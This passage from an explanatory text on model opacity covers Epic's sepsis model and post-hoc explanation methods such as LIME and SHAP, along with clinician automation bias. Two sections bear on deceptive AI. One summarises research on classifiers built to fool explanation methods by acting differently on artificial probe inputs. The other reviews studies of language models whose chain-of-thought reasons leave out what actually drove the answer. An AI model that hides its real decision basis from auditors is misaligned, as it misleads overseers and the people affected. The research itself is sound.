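Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's medical centre, the difference came mainly from the prediction target. Epic identified sepsis cases by billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said the model had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores recorded after a clinician intervened.

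*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says the model probably performed poorly in part because it uses antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score and set off an alert about a condition the doctor is already treating. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

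Epic disputed the Michigan result. It told Tech Brew (2021) that the test lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the model. It also told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins and what counts as a case. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits, they counted 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases. But a doctor reading the pop-up could not have known that "sepsis" meant a billing code, and Epic's argument about tuning doesn't address that.

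Epic's sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, not a deep network. It used the same readable kind of formula as traditional credit scoring, fitted to discourage large weights. But Epic treated the model as proprietary, and ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* reports that the investigator behind the Michigan study saw a need to better understand how it worked. Secrecy, one of Burrell's three forms of opacity, can thus prevent outsiders from examining even a simple model.

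Despite the secrecy, the Michigan researchers could show that the model performed badly overall, because they had thousands of scores and the records of what happened to the patients. But they could not tell from that evidence which entry had caused the alert for the patient in bed 12.

### What version 2 changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can adapt it to their own past patients, and it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes.

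The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Version 2 outperformed version 1 in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But false alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The score also means different things in different places. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A doctor who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what a 20 means. Dutta and colleagues point out that the score is not a percentage, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

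Two organisations each hold part of the knowledge about version 2 of the model. Epic chose the type of model, its inputs and its training settings, while Mass General Brigham matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. Dutta and colleagues say that Epic's customers can get full details of how it developed the model, so a hospital's data team can learn a good deal about it. Patients and independent researchers do not have the same access. The model has also become harder to interpret, as with credit scores made of many trees.

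According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 used version 2 for live predictions.

### When the model that decided is gone

Replacing a model can make its past recommendations harder to investigate, even if it improves future ones. If a family complains that a hospital missed a case of sepsis while using version 1, running the patient's file through version 2 shows only what a different model would have done. To investigate the complaint, the hospital needs the old model, the old threshold and the patient's data as they stood at the time.

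With embeddings, mixing two versions can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the hiring service retrains its networks and the job's embedding changes from (0.6, −0.2) to (0.2, 0.6), as in the swap above. An investigator who compares the new job embedding with the candidates' old embeddings gets 0.48 for A and −0.04 for B. The investigator might conclude that A should have won easily, but the scores are meaningless because the job and candidate embeddings come from different versions.

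Preserving the input is difficult because medical records change after the event. If a nurse takes blood at 1 p.m. and the laboratory reports the result at 3 p.m., the record may later show the result under the time of the sample. Someone who reconstructs the 2 p.m. score from that record will use a result that the model did not have. The safe method is to save the exact inputs each time the model runs, together with the model version, the score, the threshold, any business rules and what appeared on the screen. A model that runs every 15 minutes produces 288 such entries during a three-day stay. A system that saves only the alerts will have no record of the scores for a patient it failed to flag.

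The four health systems in the 2026 study kept version 1 running silently after version 2 took over the alerts, which let the researchers compare the two versions on the same patients. A hospital could do the same to preserve an old model for later disputes, as long as it also kept the inputs.

US hospitals are about to lose one source of information about such tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers of certified health software have had to provide details of the predictive tools they supply with it, in what regulators call "AI model cards". A rule published on October 28, 2026 removes that requirement from December 28. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* says the federal office responsible relied on developers' reports that clinical users engaged little with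 the cards. That may well be accurate, since a doctor with a pop-up on the screen has no time to read a model card, but a hospital's data team or an outside expert might need one months later. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out that many capabilities certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts and market expectations, and that hospitals should check their agreements with vendors.

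## Do explanation methods show how the output was produced?

Most explanation methods take a finished model and one case, run the model on altered versions of the case, and condense the results into something short, such as a list of features with a score for each. A lender can use these methods even if it cannot read its own network, because they only require running it many times. The resulting explanation is called post-hoc because a separate method produces it after the model has finished. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. Readers cannot judge this by how plausible the explanation sounds, because a false explanation can sound plausible and the model may have relied on something absurd.

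The two-input loan network is a good test case because the right answer is already clear. The lender refuses an applicant whose file shows a missed payment and a recent house move, which together raise her risk from 0.2 to 0.8. How much did the missed payment contribute to that increase?

### Dividing the credit

The simplest method is to delete the missed payment and run the network again. The risk falls by 0.6, so by this measure the missed payment accounts for the whole increase. Deleting the house move instead also lowers the risk by 0.6, so by the same measure the house move accounts for the whole increase too.

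*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which is designed to work on any model. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few features that matches the model's outputs on the copies as closely as possible, giving more importance to copies that more closely resemble the original. The explanation consists of the weights in that sum.

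The loan file has only four possible versions. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, each version with one mark deleted has a weight of 0.5, and the clean file has a weight of 0.1. The best-fitting sum is then −0.2 + 0.48x₁ + 0.48x₂, so LIME gives each mark 0.48. If all four versions have equal weight, each mark gets 0.3, and if the clean file has almost no weight, each gets nearly 0.6. These results differ only because the definition of "nearby" changes while the network stays the same, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave that definition to whoever runs the method. They also concede that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result.

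Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to individual predictions under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output for a baseline. Starting from the baseline, the software switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature.

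Suppose the baseline is a clean file, (0, 0). If the missed payment is added first, the risk stays at 0.2, and the house move then raises it to 0.8, so the house move gets the whole 0.6. If the house move is added first, the missed payment gets the whole 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives each mark 0.3. If the baseline is instead a customer who has a missed payment but has not moved, (1, 0), the missed payment gets 0 because the baseline already includes it, and the house move gets 0.6. The second result is a sensible answer for an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her when it accepts other people with a missed payment.

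In practice the baseline is usually a group of past cases. If a fraction p₁ of the group has a missed payment, a fraction p₂ has moved, and the two are unrelated, the missed payment's share in this network is

0.3 × (1 − p₁) × (1 + p₂)

If 10% of the comparison group have a missed payment and half have moved recently, the missed payment's share is 0.405 and the house move's is 0.165. Swapping the two percentages swaps the shares. A lender could therefore change the main "reason" for a refusal by comparing the applicant with a different set of customers.

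| Method | Missed payment | House move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one mark and run again | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shapley, group with 10% missed payments and 50% moves | 0.405 | 0.165 |

Each row in the table is calculated correctly under its own rule, but someone who receives only one row cannot tell what the others would have been.

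Lundberg and Lee have a strong argument for preferring Shapley values to a more arbitrary division. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive method of this type with three desirable properties: the shares add up exactly to the difference between the output and the base value, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But the proof assumes a baseline has already been chosen, so it does not determine whether the missed payment's share should be 0.3 or 0.

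Somebody also has to decide how to fill in the features that the software temporarily leaves out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still counts Shapley values among the most popular approaches to explaining models, and describes two variants, observational and interventional. The observational variant fills the gaps with values typical of people who resemble the applicant in the features already included. This can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. If all of one broker's customers have both marks, the expected risk given the broker alone is 0.8, so the broker gets a share of the credit even though the loan network has no input for it. The interventional variant draws the missing values from the whole group, whether or not its members resemble the applicant. It gives the broker no credit, but it runs the model on combinations of facts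 that may not occur in any real file.

### Maps and nearest alternatives

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours each pixel according to its importance for the output. The basic version uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as one pixel changes very slightly. In the loan network, the gradient for the refused applicant is 0.6 for each mark. A popular variant, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real image. With a clean loan file as the baseline, it gives each mark 0.3, because the network's only unit stays off for the first half of the path.

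A counterfactual explanation states a small change in the input that would have changed the decision, rather than giving each input a share of the result. Software produces one by searching for the closest possible input that gets a different decision, and the difference between the two inputs is the explanation (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*). The refused applicant has two such explanations. She would have got the loan without the missed payment, and she would also have got it if she had not moved house. Both statements are true and involve a single change, so the lender can choose which one to send. If she receives the first, she may check her payment record and find that the entry is false, but if she receives the second, she will probably just wait until she has lived at the new address for a year.

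Real data can yield many counterfactual explanations for a single decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for every individual in German Credit, a standard research dataset of loan applicants with 20 features each, under a common black-box model. Which explanation counts as "closest" also depends on how the software weighs a change in income against, say, a change in the length of the loan.

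### Scrambling the network

Researchers cannot check a saliency map for a large image network as easily as an explanation of the loan network, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found another way to check. If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

The first test replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. After each step, new saliency maps were compared with the originals. The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images. Such a network has no sound reason for its output, so a saliency map cannot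 show one.

The plain gradient passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect patterns across an image. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back through the network, failed, and so did a method combining it with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. They looked convincing because they picked out the edges of objects, but an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

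The outline of a bird remained visible in Integrated Gradients maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, lost their relation to the original almost immediately. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) draws attention to this gap between the measured change and what a viewer would notice. The gap matters for medical images because a map highlighting the lung would reassure a radiologist, but a method that follows outlines could highlight the lung even if the network had relied on the metal marker in the corner.

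The test has since become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image network with built-in maps, and the maps changed greatly when the weights did. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that a map depends on the network in some way, and two maps that contradict each other can both depend on the same network.

### When explanations disagree

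Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies how often explanation methods disagree. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

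The researchers then measured how much explanation methods disagree by applying six of them, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models for four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of several thousand American defendants, with risk ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders of importance. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On images, agreement ranged from strong to almost none. LIME and SHAP, which worked with large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

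Such comparisons are arguably unfair because the methods measure different things. In the loan network, the figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for the missed payment are all correct, and a careful analyst could explain why they differ. But the analyst would have to know which figure suits the purpose, and Krishna and colleagues found little sign that practitioners know this. They showed pairs of conflicting explanations to a second group, from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

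*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, to a degree the developer can adjust. A model trained this way may be easier to describe, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose applicants' income and rent rise and fall together, and a lender trains two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and rent first for the other, but a stable ranking must stay the same when the lender replaces one model with the other. Leaving the two features tied would avoid this conflict,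 but a complete ranking must put one ahead. An applicant who wants to know about one past refusal can give up stability, because only the model that refused her matters. She should still expect a different main reason if the lender retrains its model, even if nothing in her file has changed.

### What a share does not say about changing the feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, a large positive share for debt doesn't imply that paying off debt would lower the risk, and a share of zero doesn't imply that debt is irrelevant. People tend to draw both conclusions because they read an attribution as advice.

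The second one fails even for a traditional scorecard. If the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula for a weighted sum gives each feature

share = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

An applicant with exactly average debt therefore gets a share of zero for debt, no matter how heavily the model weights debt. She might conclude that debt didn't affect her score, even though paying some off would improve it.

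A SHAP explanation can mislead someone about how to lower her risk score when a feature's effect changes direction. Suppose, as in FinRegLab's account of credit models, that people who use almost none of their available credit are riskier than people who use an average amount. For someone who uses 2% of her credit, the model estimates an above-average risk, and SHAP correctly shows that her credit use raised the estimate. If she responds by using even less credit, her estimated risk will rise further.

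The general theorem covers every method that is "complete", meaning that the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and "linear", meaning that when features do not interact, each gets the share it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Under the theorem, if someone uses the shares to tell whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output, the success rate they can guarantee for models where it increases and the rate they can guarantee for models where it decreases add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin also gives a total of 1, because it is right half the time in each case.

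The proof relies on these methods comparing the applicant with a baseline that may be far from her. One model's output may rise near her file while another's falls. A mathematician can change each model's outputs far from her file until the method gives the same share for both. These changes don't affect the outputs near her file, so the share can't show whether they rise or fall there. This works for flexible models such as neural networks, but not for weighted sums.

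This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, but a particular lender's network may not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They picked 20 cases and moved each feature they tested slightly up and down to see how the network's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, presumably because they examine how the network behaves near the case. On images, every method was close to guessing.

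Outside lending, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Such a conclusion could influence who gets into a trial, but under the theorem it is not guaranteed to be better than a guess.

An alternative is to choose a specific question and run the model many times to answer it. For example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes in ten features affect the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the output never jumps abruptly. A lender with a small network could easily do this, but its applicants cannot run the model at all.

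Another response is to give credit to groups of features rather than to single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends this, showing that single-feature attribution fails even for extremely simple functions if their features are correlated. In the loan network, the missed payment and the house move would get one combined score of 0.6, which is what an accurate explanation needs to convey.

### Where attributions earn their keep

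Attributions have a good record in debugging, where developers look for faults in their own models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on an old collection of internet discussions to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Like the pneumonia network that could tell hospitals apart, the classifier relied on a shortcut that its accuracy score did not reveal.

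Imperfect explanations can still be useful for debugging. The developer can look at hundreds of them, so a few bad ones do little harm. An explanation only has to suggest a possible cause, which the developer can then test by deleting the headers and retraining the model. If the suspicion was wrong, the developer has lost an afternoon. The developer also has good reason to want the truth. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

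Bordt and colleagues, who are among the harshest critics of post-hoc explanations, accept that they are useful in such cooperative settings, including scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis. They call a setting adversarial when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want different things. A bank that has refused a loan has no interest in giving the customer arguments against the refusal. The customer receives one explanation, from the bank, and cannot test it.

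### Explanations chosen by the other side

The crudest danger is that someone deliberately builds a model to deceive the explanation method. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial files, which often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that exploited this difference. The classifiers based their decisions about real people on race or gender alone, but used harmless features for files that looked artificial. In tests with records of defendants, communities and loan applicants, the explanations largely pointed to harmless features. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. Researchers have since worked on defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). An examiner who could read the code might also discover such a trick.

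A lender can influence the explanation without cheating, however, by choosing among respectable methods. Bordt and colleagues explained one model's prediction for one person in four standard ways. Under one version of SHAP, the first of 12 features had a strong influence, while under a method based on counterfactuals, the ninth had the most. The lender can also choose the comparison group. In an artificial example with two groups of people, switching the comparison from one group to the whole population shifted almost all the attributed influence from one feature to the other.

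The explanation also depends on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical applicant under one model also worked under another. A bank that picked its model partly for the explanations it produces would be hard to catch, because it could truthfully say that the model was accurate and the explanation method was standard.

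Bordt and colleagues conclude that for a complicated black box, there is generally no unique true reason for even an expert with full access to find. This seems too strong if it means that nothing definite is true of a refusal. In the loan network, deleting either mark reverses the decision, and anyone who can run the network can confirm this. Their argument is more convincing against requiring one number per feature or one counterfactual per customer, since somebody must then choose among possible explanations. They advise outside examiners who can run a model to ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions themselves.

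### Reasons that a language model writes itself

Language models can explain their answers in prose without a separate method. Many now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A bank could ask such a model to assess a loan file and receive a recommendation with a page of reasons. The same network generates both, and it may have reached the recommendation differently from how the page describes, even though the page looks like a record of the process. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku got to Austin both through Texas and directly from Dallas, so the explanation "Dallas is in Texas" would have described only one of its routes.

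Researchers test a model's written reasons by changing the reasoning or the question and checking whether the reasons and the answer change as they should. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews early experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or rephrased it. If the model gives the same answer after losing half of its reasoning, the missing half probably did not affect the answer. Other tests add a hint to the question. In a lending case, for example, an examiner could add a note saying that a senior manager expects a refusal. If the note turns an approval into a refusal but the written reasons discuss only the applicant's debts, they omit what changed the decision.

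Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also considers contradictions that arise without them. An examiner could ask a model whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, and separately whether B is a greater risk than A. If the model answers yes both times and supports each answer with a different argument, it has fitted at least one of the arguments to the answer. The paper found that "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before replying, are generally more faithful than others but not entirely faithful.

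*Lie to Me* reviews research that suggests the same, with reservations. One study found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But it used only multiple-choice exam questions and one kind of hint, designed to exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. Other work found that a model's reasoning can look faithful while omitting key factors, and that how often this happens varies sharply between model families. Early results also suggested that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. A bank therefore cannot assume that a good result on exam questions will hold for loan files.

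A model's reasoning can also differ from its final answer. One study in the review found that the draft reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same kind of divergence in open-weight models. If that pattern holds in lending, an applicant who receives only the final letter gets the less reliable account.

False reasons are easier to detect than missing ones. If a rejection letter cites a missed payment, an examiner with access to the model can delete the missed payment and run the file again to see whether the result changes. If the model relied on the applicant's neighbourhood and the letter omits it, the examiner has to suspect the neighbourhood mattered before they can test it.

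## What do experts do with a recommendation they cannot trace?

A radiologist or a loan officer can usually only compare a model's recommendation with their own view of the case. If the two differ, the expert has to decide which is wrong without knowing how the model reached its answer.

Experts can rely too much or too little on a recommendation they cannot trace. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Under-use is disregarding correct advice. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when it comes from a reluctance to trust software. Some studies have found both mistakes in the same group of people.

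### Three departments in one hospital

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months and more than 500 hours watching radiologists at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They studied 40 radiologists in three departments and took notes on over 1,000 cases. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third used X-rays of children's hands to judge how far their bones had matured.

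The three departments each had their own AI tool based on neural networks. In published tests, all three tools had performed about as well as radiologists, but their output included no reasons. The lung tool drew a circle on the scan, the breast tool placed small shapes on the mammogram, and the bone tool entered an age in the draft report. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result.

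In all three departments, the radiologist's judgment differed from the tool's output in most of the cases the researchers observed. These differences made the radiologists less certain. One of them said the bone tool made her wonder whether she knew how to read bone ages. A colleague in the breast department could not see why the tool had marked some calcium deposits and not others that looked identical to her.

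Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the tool. When it circled an unexpected spot, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot continued as a blood vessel, adjusted the contrast and pulled up older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these habits "AI interrogation practices". One doctor rejected one of three unexpected circles and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two marked areas as pieces of bone.

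These doctors never learned why the tool had circled those spots, but the scan contained enough evidence for them to judge whether there was a nodule. Similarly, the operator who checks a security alert against the video can judge the alert without knowing why the system raised it.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. Each radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per patient. Spending one more minute per patient investigating the marks would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. The radiologists had also spent years looking at marks on tissue they had already judged normal.

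Doctors in the bone-age department had difficulty because they had nothing further to check. They had one X-ray and a textbook with one standard picture for each year of age, while the tool gave finer answers, such as 11 years and 8 months. A doctor who disagreed with the tool could only look at the same two pictures again, and this rarely changed her mind.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference between departments depended on whether the tool reduced the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. The departments did not differ noticeably in their attitudes to AI, and senior and junior doctors used the tools in similar ways. But a comparison of three departments with three different tools cannot show which factor mattered most.

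The study also cannot show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses, because the researchers lacked full information on what later happened to the patients. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more images because of an area on her mammogram that the breast tool had not marked. The new images looked benign. Following the tool might have spared her the second visit, but without a long-term outcome nobody could be sure the tool was right.

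Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts accept or ignore results without reflection, the arrangement is much closer to automation than to collaboration. This is convincing for a doctor who accepts every result, but less so for one who ignores them all, since that doctor works much as they would without the tool, apart from the time spent opening the results.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

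*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a field study from outside medicine, gives a more encouraging picture of human judgment. It examines a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that receives reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Screeners see a risk score that software calculates from county records, and they decide which reports the county should investigate. For the highest scores the default is to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

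For a time, a technical fault fed the model wrong values for some of its inputs, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required approval.

The screeners could not trace the score, but they had information it did not include, such as what the caller had said. The errors also affected decisions about real families, which is rare in this research. However, the finding describes a tendency over many calls. Screeners still followed some of the faulty scores, and the overall tendency did not help the families in those cases.

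### When the advice is wrong

Researchers cannot plant errors in real patients' diagnoses, so most of the evidence on automation bias comes from experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 were wrong.

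| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was correct | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy less among more experienced radiologists, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the advice was wrong. The comparison is between good and bad advice, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have done without advice.

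A smaller experiment found that experience gave much better protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on scans, some of which carried false marks from an AI tool. Without the tool, the inexperienced readers had rated these falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the marks, they did so in only 7. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. The groups were so small that one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could have changed the result.

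A tool can also mislead experts by leaving a problem unmarked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Such omissions are harder to catch than false marks because nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to look again.

The most detailed recent experiment used a working model that made real mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the model's estimate on screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

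The model reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories often need to know whether a sample is above a threshold, such as the minimum of 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, and found 67 cases out of 560 in which an expert had switched sides to agree with the model. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

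These 38 harmful switches make up 7% of the 560 assessments, which is the rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report. The chance that an expert will follow wrong advice must be higher, since the 560 include many assessments in which the model was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But the experts never did a second round without the model, and some might have changed their answers anyway, because people's estimates of tumour cells vary.

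Most experts moved their estimates part of the way towards the model's figure, an effect known as anchoring. In the researchers' statistical analysis, an expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in their final estimate, and the model's had a weight of 0.44. For example, if a sample contains 30% tumour cells, the pathologist estimates 32% and the model estimates 12%, a compromise halfway between the two estimates is 22%. That is below the threshold, so the pathologist reaches the same wrong answer as the model despite rejecting its figure.

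Compromising is sensible when two estimates are equally good, but the experts also compromised, though less, when the model's estimate was poor.

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common (there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it), but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, and the weight experts gave the model's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts with more years in the profession relied on the model less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a clock on the screen, so the countdown may not reproduce how they behave at work.

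### What explanations changed

The pathologists' screens gave some explanation by showing which cells the model had detected and example images that illustrated its reasoning. Other experiments have tested directly whether such explanations help experts reject bad advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these studies, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw explanations,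 which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed with each kind of help.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

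The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. For example, a highlight on an irrelevant part of an X-ray suggests that the model may be using a shortcut, but a doctor who takes the highlight as a sign of disease will think the model has found relevant evidence.

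Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

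Bad explanations can also spoil good advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

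| Help available | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, but the improvement in accuracy from adding the explanation was too small to rule out chance. Most of the benefit went to junior clinicians, and the senior ones changed little.

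For ten cases, the researchers then kept the model's dose but shuffled the explanation, so that each contribution was attached to the wrong fact. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations did not happen to make medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the change. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the junior clinicians.

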